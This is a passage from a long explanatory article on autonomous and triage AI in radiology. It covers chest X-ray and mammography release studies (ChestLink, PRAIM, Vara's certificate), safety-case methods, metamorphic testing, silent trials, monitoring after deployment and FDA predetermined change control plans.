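Even a good system would probably fail this test. If the true miss rate is 0.3 per 1,000, similar to the Norwegian figures, there is an 83% chance of at least one miss in 6,000 exams. One miss raises the requirement to about 9,500 exams. A programme would need roughly 65,000 released exams to have an 80% chance of showing that a true rate of 0.3 per 1,000 is below 0.5. A site that screens 20,000 women a year and releases 57% of the exams would take almost six years to collect that many. By then the maker would almost certainly have changed the software, and strictly speaking the count would start again.

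### ChestLink and the meaning of "normal"

Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* presents ChestLink as the first approved imaging product to make a diagnosis on its own, although IDx-DR preceded it by four years. In *Autonomous Radiology AI*, the consultancy Hardian Health says it would prefer the term "partial autonomy" because ChestLink reports only X-rays without abnormalities, but it still considers this a significant breakthrough.

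Oxipit said at the time that ChestLink had processed more than 500,000 X-rays in pilots with a sensitivity of 99% and no clinically relevant errors, according to AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*. Such a claim depends on how thoroughly people checked the released X-rays, because errors can't be counted unless someone looks for them. A later announcement by Oxipit (2022) describes a Finnish study of 10,000 primary care X-rays, in which sensitivity was 99.8% and specificity 36.4%. The software cleared only about a third of the normal X-rays because its operating point was cautious.

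Danish researchers tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 hospital patients. Morton (2023), in *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*, reports that the software could take up to 28% of the normal X-rays off radiologists' lists. Only about 28% of all the X-rays were normal, according to *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, which reports a sensitivity of 99.1% for the software. On those figures, ChestLink would have released about 130 X-rays, or 8.5% of the total, and about 10 of them would have shown some abnormality.

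The same paper reports a test of a different system on 522 X-rays, 458 of them normal. That system caught 62 of the 64 abnormal ones, a lower sensitivity than ChestLink's, and cleared 346 of the normal ones, so it would have released 348 X-rays, 2 of them abnormal. A smaller share of its released X-rays were abnormal than of ChestLink's, mainly because it was tested on fewer abnormal X-rays. Screening mammography suits autonomous release for the same reason, since more than 99 in 100 women screened have no cancer.

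How serious the 10 abnormal X-rays in Denmark were depends partly on what counts as normal. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that radiologists have no agreed definition. An old rib fracture or the expected changes after an operation may need no action, and some studies would class such an X-ray as "unremarkable" and others as abnormal. Nash and colleagues want the profession or regulators to settle this before hospitals release any results without a clinician's review. They add that even a truly normal X-ray can mislead. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may still need a CT scan, and software cannot identify that need from the image alone.

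### What PRAIM tested

Vara cites PRAIM, a study in the German breast screening programme, as an important part of the evidence for its certificate. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Vara initiated the study, and Stefan Bunk is the company's chief technology officer.

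In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram, and if either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. During the study, each radiologist could choose for each exam whether to use Vara's viewer or the usual software.

Vara's AI gave assessments only for the least and most suspicious exams. It tagged the least suspicious exams "normal" in the worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it provided a "safety net". The radiologist first read the exam without help, and if she judged it clear, an alert showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

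| | At least one radiologist used Vara's viewer | Neither did |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 (adjusted) | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 (adjusted) | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Exams tagged normal | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Recalls after a normal tag | 1,905 | 1,162 |
| Cancers found after a normal tag | 20 | 25 |

The adjusted detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The adjustment matters a lot, because the raw rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without. Some radiologists read the normal-tagged exams in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had a better zoom tool. This moved cancers into the comparison group, so Eisemann and colleagues had to abandon their original analysis. Instead, they gave the most weight to exams that, judging by the tag and the pair of radiologists,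 could easily have ended up in either group. Their checks suggest that this removed the bias, but a randomized trial such as MASAI avoids the problem.

The best evidence for autonomous release in PRAIM is that radiologists found few cancers by reading the exams the AI had tagged normal. In the AI group, they recalled 1,905 women despite a normal tag and found 20 cancers, or one for every 95 recalls, compared with one for every seven across the whole group. At the average reading time of 39 seconds, two radiologists would have spent about 3,400 hours in total on the tagged exams, or 170 hours per cancer. The safety net led to 541 recalls and the detection of 204 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues say radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the second reader might have caught some.

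Eisemann and colleagues then recalculated the results as if nobody had read the tagged exams. Detection was still 16.7% higher than without AI, recalls were 15.0% lower, and radiologists had 56.7% fewer exams to read. Reading time would fall by less, about 46% in the AI group, because radiologists already read tagged exams faster than others.

This calculation used exams that radiologists had already read. The higher detection rate comes from the AI's help with suspicious exams, which a programme could use while still having radiologists read every mammogram. The calculation also keeps two readers for exams without a tag, whereas Vara's certificate requires only one. And it assumes that radiologists would read the remaining exams just as well with the easy ones removed. Cancer would be present in about 16 of every 1,000 remaining exams, up from 6. Nash and colleagues worry that reading only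 difficult cases would tire radiologists and shift their sense of what normal looks like, though a higher share of cancers might also keep them alert.

The 20 cancers may also understate what a careful reader would find. Among tagged exams, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 0.23 in the comparison group. The tag may have made them less suspicious, although they recalled slightly more of the tagged women in the AI group, which doesn't fit that explanation. With only 45 cancers in total, the difference could be due to chance.

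The paper has no data on interval cancers, which take two to three years of follow-up to count. Releasing the exams without review would not add to these cancers, because the radiologists had missed them too, but they still count toward the total miss rate. The 45 known cancers amount to 0.17 per 1,000 tagged exams. If tagged women had interval cancers at a fifth of the rate in MASAI's control group, the total would be 0.52 per 1,000, just over the limit in the earlier example.

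Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a study in Córdoba, Spain, that tested something closer to autonomous release. It compared standard double reading with a procedure in which exams that Transpara scored as low-risk were classified as normal without a radiologist reading them. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Among 31,301 women, the procedure cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000. It also raised recalls from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about seven more recalls for each additional cancer. Fewer readings therefore do not always mean fewer recalls, though PRAIM's calculation might suggest they do.

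### Vara's certificate and its monitoring system

Vara's software had already received European certification as an independent second reader in October 2025. The new certificate is for a Class IIb device, meaning medium to high risk. Vara says the certification was possible only because of a safety system called ATMON (Autonomous-Triage Monitoring), in a press release published by its investor VI Partners, *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026).

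According to Vara, ATMON sets and monitors each site's operating point. It tracks changes in mammography machines, the health of the computer system, daily performance signals, and the site's cancer detection and recall rates. If any of these moves outside defined limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists.

Some of these signals would reveal a problem quickly. At a site that screens 20,000 women a year, a new machine that raised the share of normal tags from 57% to 70% would stand out within a week. Missed cancers are much harder to see. Such a site would find about 134 cancers a year, give or take 12 by chance, so a real fall of 10% could look like chance variation. At PRAIM's rate, the site's released exams would include about two cancers a year that radiologists would have found. If that number doubled, the site's detection rate would hardly change, and the extra two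 would go unnoticed at screening because nobody reads the released exams.

Nearly everything known about ATMON comes from Vara. The company has not published the limits, so outsiders can't judge how large a change would trigger a return to full reading. A programme would also want to know how often the system has raised a false alarm and whether it has ever caught a real fault. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* notes that Vara has not named the notified body that assessed the product, and that PRAIM tested AI-supported double reading, a different procedure from the one in the certificate. It advises screening programmes to keep that difference in mind, but does not treat it as proof that the certification is unsound.

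Vara also presents ATMON as the human oversight that the EU AI Act will require for medical devices from 2028. It is unclear whether ATMON would satisfy Article 14, which also covers overriding individual results, because ATMON monitors a site's overall results and no one looks at the individual woman's mammogram.

### Who accepts autonomous release

As of early December 2026, no breast screening programme is known to have adopted Vara's autonomous triage. The certificate allows Vara to sell the function but does not require anyone to use it. Vara did not expect immediate adoption and says any rollout will follow national guidelines. It argues that guideline writers previously had no certified product to consider.

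In 2020 the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America told the FDA that autonomous AI was not yet safe, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Leaders Urge Proceeding with Caution with Autonomous AI* (2020). They thought developers had not tested the tools enough and that no framework existed for doing so. The evidence has grown since then, but many researchers still want a human reader. Jessie Gommers, first author of the MASAI trial's final results, says in ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* that the trial does not support replacing health professionals with AI.

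The UK is taking a smaller step by testing whether software can replace the second of the two radiologists, in a trial of 700,000 women at 30 sites (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). German guidance is more permissive. According to a guideline quoted in DocCheck's *Was ist besser als zwei Ärzte*, AI used as a substitute has the potential to reduce the work of double reading with results at least as good.

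UK law currently rules out autonomous release of chest X-ray results because, as Nash and colleagues explain, the regulations on medical radiation require a human to be the final signatory of a report. Data protection law may also entitle patients to refuse a diagnosis made by software alone, so a hospital would have to keep a second pathway for them. Autonomous AI also seems to have little support among patients. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology, but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI.

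Nash and colleagues would accept autonomous reporting if the software met the profession's standards for human reporting and radiologists kept checking a random selection of the released X-rays. The UK has about 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. A cancer on one of those unread X-rays is also missed, at least for a time.

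They also want agreement on who is liable, which no framework yet settles. The instructions for most radiology AI make the clinician who uses it responsible for every decision, but that makes little sense when no clinician has seen the image. Some people would hold the manufacturer liable and others the hospital that deployed the software. The manufacturer could argue that it disclosed the miss rate and the hospital chose to accept it, and the hospital could respond that it used a certified product as instructed. Nash and colleagues expect future court cases to decide much of this.

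## Arguing that a system is safe, and monitoring it in use

A hospital that lets software change the order in which X-rays are read, or release some of them unread, should be able to explain why it considers this safe. Engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power write such explanations as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They begin with one claim about the whole system and divide it into smaller claims until they can support each with evidence, such as a test result. They state their assumptions, because the argument holds only if they are true.

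In engineering, a defeater is a fact that would undermine a claim or break its link to the evidence. Suppose a hospital claims that its software finds lung cancers, and cites a test in which the software found 96% of them. Someone then discovers that the test left out every cancer that radiologists had overlooked. The 96% figure is still correct, but it no longer supports the claim as written.

### A sketch for chest X-ray triage

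Seven NHS trusts in Greater Manchester prepared to use software from Annalise.ai to move suspicious chest X-rays up the reporting queue, as Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. The software detects 124 findings, but "cancer" is not one of them, so the trusts had to choose which findings would give an X-ray priority, and they chose 32. The table shows an invented safety case for a similar tool, with the paper's results as part of the evidence. Its main claim is that reordering the queue does not expose the hospital's patients to unacceptable delay.

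| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it | What experts have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff know how the tool could cause harm | Workshop with radiologists and engineers | A hazard nobody listed | Which hazards are credible |
| The tool gives priority to nearly all visible lung cancers | It flagged 1,229 of 1,282 past cases | Cancers missing from the test | Which X-rays showed an abnormality |
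| Other patients can safely wait longer | Calculated waiting times | A growing backlog | How long is too long |
| The tool works on this hospital's images | Technical checks and a silent trial | A new X-ray machine | Which image changes are harmless |
| Staff will notice if it gets worse | Monitoring | A fault that leaves the monitored figures unchanged | Whether a re-read X-ray is normal |

The second claim has the firmest evidence, because a cancer registry confirmed every case. But the researchers included only patients whose original X-ray report mentioned an abnormality needing follow-up. They cite an investigation that found up to 20% of lung cancers are not detectable on a chest X-ray. If the tool flagged none of those, its sensitivity for all lung cancers would be about 77%, so the claim has to keep the word "visible".

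The third claim depends on arithmetic and on a value judgment. Suppose a department has a backlog of 1,000 X-rays and reads 100 a day, so each waits about 10 days. With the chosen settings, the tool flags 22 of every 100 X-rays, and radiologists read those the same day. That leaves 78 readings a day for the others, which now wait about 13 days. If the tool misses a cancer, that X-ray is read about three days later than it would have been without the tool.

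Bramley and colleagues also tested a broader list of 41 findings. It caught 18 more of the 1,282 cancers but flagged 38% of all X-rays, which would lengthen the wait for the unflagged X-rays to about 16 days. A group of radiologists, reporting radiographers and respiratory physicians preferred the list of 32 findings. Another group could have read the same data correctly and chosen differently.

### AMLAS and the English standards

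Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), at the University of York, published a method for writing safety cases about machine learning, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. It has six stages:

1. Define the model's role, its surroundings and the hazards it could contribute to.
2. Turn the safety requirements into measurable targets.
3. Justify the data.
4. Record and justify how developers trained the model.
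5. Test the model on data its developers have not used.
6. Check that it stays safe once installed.

Each stage has a template for its part of the argument. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), a later account, uses the example of a car that has to recognize stop signs. Engineers conclude from the car's speed and braking distance that the software must detect a sign in 95% of video frames taken within 80 metres of it.

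Stage 2 is harder for the triage tool. Physics determines braking distance, and a stop sign is either there or not. A target for X-rays depends on how much harm a delay does, and someone has to check whether the tool meets it using labels on which radiologists may disagree. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy is difficult to specify when labelling needs judgment, and suggest that staff training may help, although training can't make the boundary of a disease clearer. They also list the choice of precise safety metrics as an open question. The method mainly covers conventional machine learning, so tools that use language models to draft reports would need additional methods.

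In England, two standards require this kind of work. DCB0129 applies to companies that make health software and DCB0160 to the organizations that use it. The maker assesses the product's risks in general, and the hospital assesses them again for its own staff, equipment and patients. Both have to keep a hazard log, write a safety case and appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician.

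The current versions, DCB0129 version 4.2 and DCB0160 version 3.2, date from 2018. Health bodies must "have regard to" them, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* overstates this duty by describing the standards as legally required. Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026 allow future versions to be made mandatory, including for suppliers. Focus groups for the review found that the standards do not adequately cover AI or monitoring after installation, and that enforcement is too weak. The consultation on revising them closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

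### Tests that need no right answer

A hospital can test much of the system mechanically, even though nobody can write a unit test for "this X-ray shows early cancer". The simplest tests are input checks. A tool approved for frontal chest X-rays of adults should reject knee X-rays, side views and X-rays of children, so the tester knows the right response in each case.

Repeatability tests compare answers that ought to match. In *Validation in Zambia of a cervical screening strategy*, software classified smartphone photographs of the cervix as normal, indeterminate or precancer. Researchers gave it two photographs from the same visit for each of 920 patients, and the results matched for 79% of them. For 23 patients, the software classified one photograph as normal and the other as precancer, so at least one of the two answers must be wrong.

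Some systems also give different answers for the same image. *Quantitative estimation of pleural effusion volume on chest radiography* reports on a general-purpose AI model that estimated the volume of fluid around the lung. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, its repeated answers scored 0.99 within a session but 0.88 between sessions.

Metamorphic testing extends the idea to inputs that differ in a known way. Testers change an input and check whether the output changes as it should, a rule they call a metamorphic relation. For contrast, they can stretch or shrink each pixel's distance from the image's average brightness:

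new pixel = average + c × (old pixel − average)

With c = 1.1, contrast rises by 10%, which should leave the diagnosis alone. If f(x) is the system's score for the original image, x′ is the altered image and ε is a tolerance fixed in advance, the relation is:

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε

Other relations specify the direction in which the output should change. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026), which concerns intensive-care records, gives the example of raising a patient's age by ten years. If the model's risk score should rise with age, the relation is f(x′) ≥ f(x) − ε.

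A small change in score can still change a decision. Say an X-ray scores 0.62, the operating point is 0.60 and the tolerance is 0.10. If the contrast change lowers the score to 0.57, the system passes, but the X-ray loses its priority. A hospital should therefore count changed decisions as well as changed scores.

Somebody also has to decide which image changes are harmless. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) tests chest X-ray models with contrast factors from 0.2 to 2.5. At 0.2, a spot 50 grey levels brighter than average becomes only 10 levels brighter, and a faint nodule might disappear, so a changed answer could be correct. *Metamorphic Testing for the Medical Image Classification Model* (2022) criticizes earlier work for borrowing general-purpose image changes that make poor tests in medicine. For example, a mirror image should not affect a yes-or-no answer about pneumonia, but it puts the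 heart on the wrong side and should change any answer that mentions left or right.

Rehman and Izurieta (2025), in *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems*, measured how many faults such tests catch. They planted seven faults, one at a time, in each of two programs that learn to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays. Their seven relations included blurring the images, rotating them, scattering dots over them and adding a small rectangle near the edge. Training involves chance, so two runs of a correct program give slightly different models. For each relation, Rehman and Izurieta therefore trained the program 30 times on the original images and 30 times on altered ones, and treated a statistically significant difference in the answers as a sign of a fault.

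The relations exposed 12 of the 14 faults. The fault that survived in each program made the model give every image the same answer, and no amount of blurring changes an answer that never changes. A system that cleared every patient would pass all seven tests. (The study looked for mistakes in the code that trains a model. A hospital that buys a finished product can't retrain it, so it can only alter the images.)

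One remedy is to include changes that should alter the answer. *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* pairs these with changes that should not, because a model that has memorized a result will repeat it even after the question changes. For X-rays, a tester could digitally insert a nodule and check that the score goes up. *PSF-Med* (2026) tests medical models that answer written questions about images, and checks what happens when the image is removed. A model that gives the same answer without the image was probably not using it.

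Finished models can fail these tests even when they are highly accurate. AuntMinnie's *bone age prediction models may not perform as well in real world* describes a University of Maryland study of software that estimates a child's age from a hand X-ray. The software won an international competition in 2017 and also did well on images from elsewhere. But it gave inconsistent estimates and made more clinically significant errors when researchers rotated the images, adjusted their brightness or contrast, or added the standard marker for left or right.

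A system that passes is consistent but may still be wrong. If it mistakes old scars for tumours, it will probably do so at every contrast setting.

### A silent trial on the hospital's own patients

Before a hospital lets a tool affect care, it can run the tool on current patients while hiding the output from staff. In this silent trial, or shadow mode, the output can't influence clinicians, so errors can't harm anyone. The Manchester trusts did this for two months in 2024 with 13,802 consecutive chest X-rays requested by family doctors, and used the results to prepare their DCB0160 safety case.

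The trial showed that the tool would move 2,987 X-rays (21.6%) up the queue. Nobody followed up the patients, so the trial did not show which of them had cancer. Bramley and colleagues assumed that 1% (138 patients) had a detectable cancer, and that the tool would find the same share of these as in the past cases (132). That leaves 6 missed cancers among 10,815 unflagged X-rays, a negative predictive value of 99.95%. If 1% had cancer, a tool that flagged nobody would have a value of 99%. The researchers describe these figures as modelled indicators, and call the result a calibration, not an independent test, because they used the same data to choose the findings and to score them.

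To measure sensitivity directly, a hospital needs enough patients with the disease. For a sensitivity of about Se, a margin of error of d either way and a prevalence of p, the number of patients is roughly:

n = 1.96² × Se × (1 − Se) / (d² × p)

If the expected sensitivity is 90%, estimating it to within 5 percentage points takes about 139 cases, and estimating it to within 10 points takes about 35.

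| Share of patients with the finding | X-rays for ±10 points | X-rays for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,500 | 13,900 |
| 0.2% | 17,500 | 69,500 |

The Manchester trial was therefore about the right size to measure sensitivity for lung cancer to within 5 percentage points, if the trusts had established which patients had the disease. An average-sized trust there would need 14 months to collect as many X-rays, and longer for the cancers to be diagnosed. For a finding present in 0.2% of patients, it would need almost six years to collect enough X-rays for the same precision.

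A smaller trial can still detect a serious failure. A tool with 90% sensitivity has only about a 1% chance of finding 14 or fewer of 20 cases, but if its sensitivity has fallen to 50%, that chance is 98%. At 1% prevalence, one of the Manchester trusts would need about two months to collect 20 cases.

*The silent trial* describes software for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than chance, when the hospital ran it silently on new patients. The researchers traced the drop to changes in the infants' ages, which kidney was obstructed, and the image format. After they corrected for these, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

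Hospitals have little guidance on how to run silent trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported statistics such as AUC, but far fewer described checking the outputs against what clinicians had established about the patients. Those that did varied in how thoroughly they checked. A silent trial also can't show how clinicians will behave once they see the output.

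### Monitoring when the truth comes late

After the tool goes live, its inputs and scores provide the quickest signals. Staff can track patients' ages, the make of X-ray machine and the share of X-rays flagged. At a hospital with 1,000 X-rays a month and a usual flag rate of 21.6%, the monthly rate will nearly always stay between about 18% and 25% if only chance is affecting it. A jump to 30% would need investigating, though a flu outbreak may have caused it rather than a fault.

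These figures can also stay steady while the tool gets worse. Such a hospital sees about ten detectable lung cancers a month. If the tool's sensitivity fell from 96% to 86%, it would miss one more each month, and the flag rate would drop by 0.1 percentage points.

Many hospitals would look next at how often radiologists disagree with the AI. This works only if the radiologists form their opinions independently of the AI. Suppose a new scanner doubles the AI's errors just as radiologists have come to trust the AI and check its answers less carefully. For simplicity, assume they never change a correct AI answer.

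| Per 1,000 results | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 50 | 100 |
| Share that radiologists catch | 60% | 30% |
| Recorded disagreements | 30 | 30 |
| Errors left in place | 20 | 70 |

The disagreement rate stays at 3% while the number of uncorrected errors more than triples. If the AI had not changed, the same loss of vigilance would have halved the disagreement rate, which a manager might have mistaken for improvement. The falling rejection rate that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues reported is ambiguous for the same reason.

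Sampled re-reading avoids this problem. A radiologist reads a random selection of X-rays, including unflagged ones, without having seen the AI's output or the original report. But missed cancers are so rare that a simple random sample seldom contains any. At the rate in the Manchester model, a sample of 500 unflagged X-rays would have about a 24% chance of including a missed cancer.

A hospital can find more misses by re-reading a larger share of the X-rays where misses are likely. It can then estimate the total in each group by dividing the misses found by the share re-read. Suppose 1,000 unflagged X-rays scored just below the threshold and 9,000 scored well below it. Radiologists re-read half of the first group and find 3 cancers, which implies about 6 in that group. They re-read 450 of the second group and find none. By the rule of three, up to 1 in 150 of the second group could still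 have cancer, or 60 patients. After 950 extra readings, the hospital knows much more about the borderline cases than about the rest. Re-reading also can't reveal cancers that radiologists generally fail to see.

Linking X-rays to pathology records can reveal cancers that the tool missed. The Manchester researchers matched the regional cancer registry to stored X-rays taken in the six months before each diagnosis. A hospital can keep doing this after the tool goes live, and count how many of the patients the tool had flagged. It should include cancers that the original X-ray report did not mention, since re-reading the X-rays is likely to miss them.

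The drawback is delay. With ten cancers a month, the hospital might review the tool whenever it has missed at least 6 of the last 60. If sensitivity is still 96%, there is a 3% chance of a false alarm. If it has fallen to 86%, there is an 86% chance of noticing the drop. But 60 cancers take six months to accumulate, and some of the diagnoses take another six months. Many findings, such as a collapsed lung, also have no registry.

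Little evidence comes from routine use. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found many proposals for overseeing AI but limited direct evidence of how organizations monitor, adapt and retire it. The infant kidney software's failure was measured on live patients, but the hospital caught it before anyone relied on the results.

Paterson and colleagues describe a tool in clinical use that helps pathologists diagnose prostate cancer. After its introduction, staff found a hazard that the original safety analysis had not listed. The tool could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue on its map. Such a case would pass a check of the classification alone, but a pathologist who relied on the map could underestimate how far the cancer extended. The discovery led the team to reopen its hazard analysis. A dashboard of flag rates would not have prompted this,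 so a hospital also needs an easy way for clinicians to report things that look wrong.

### Updates approved in advance

When monitoring reveals a problem, the maker may want to retrain the model. In the United States, a significant change normally requires a new submission to FDA. Since 2022, the law has let companies avoid a new submission with a predetermined change control plan, which FDA reviews with the original product.

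FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices, first finalized in December 2024, recommends that each plan have three parts: a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The testing part has to include acceptance criteria, so the company sets the pass mark before anyone sees the new version's results. If an update meets the criteria and stays within the plan, the company can release it without another FDA review. The law also requires a company that claims a later product is equivalent to compare it with the version FDA reviewed, not one updated under the plan. This limits the gradual decline that chains of predicates can allow.

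Setting the criteria early stops a company from loosening them to pass a disappointing update, but it does not improve the reference standard used to calculate the score. Suppose a test set contains 300 lung cancers, and a panel of experts reading the X-rays found only 200 of them. The company would not know about the other 100.

| | Current version | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Found among the panel's 200 cancers | 180 | 176 |
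| Found among the 100 the panel missed | 20 | 50 |
| Sensitivity measured against the panel | 90% | 88% |
| True sensitivity | 67% | 75% |

If the plan rejects any update that lowers sensitivity by more than one point, the company has to discard the better version. That version would also be penalized for the 30 additional cancers it found among the panel's misses, because they would count as false alarms.

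New data from hospitals may make the reference standard worse. Once radiologists have worked with the AI for a year, their signed reports include some of its uncorrected errors. A company that uses those reports as labels will train the next version on the errors, then score it as correct when it repeats them. To avoid this, the plan could require labels from readers who have not seen the AI's output, and from pathology where it exists.

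### Whether safety cases invite confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in a 2011 paper on certification that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to explain away signs that it isn't. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

Her best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had missed the danger and had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

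A hospital can easily make the same mistake. By the time staff write the safety case, managers may have signed the contract, and the product usually has a regulator's approval and a high accuracy figure. In Manchester, the supplier helped to draw up the initial priority groups, and people from the AI's maker and the company whose platform ran it co-wrote the paper. It was practical to involve them because they knew the product best, but they were poorly placed to argue against it.

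The main defence of safety cases is that a written argument gives critics something specific to attack. Bramley and colleagues explain which cancers they left out, so readers can work out that the sensitivity might be 77% for all lung cancers, which they couldn't do from the headline figure alone. AMLAS is also meant to build in some opposition by keeping the test data independent of the developers and having testers gather difficult cases with an "adversarial mindset".

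These precautions apply to the model more than to the argument that it is safe. A hospital could also ask a radiologist who had no part in choosing the product to write the case against it. For the triage tool, the radiologist would pull the X-rays of the 53 visible cancers it failed to flag, look for what they have in common, and estimate how long those patients would have waited.
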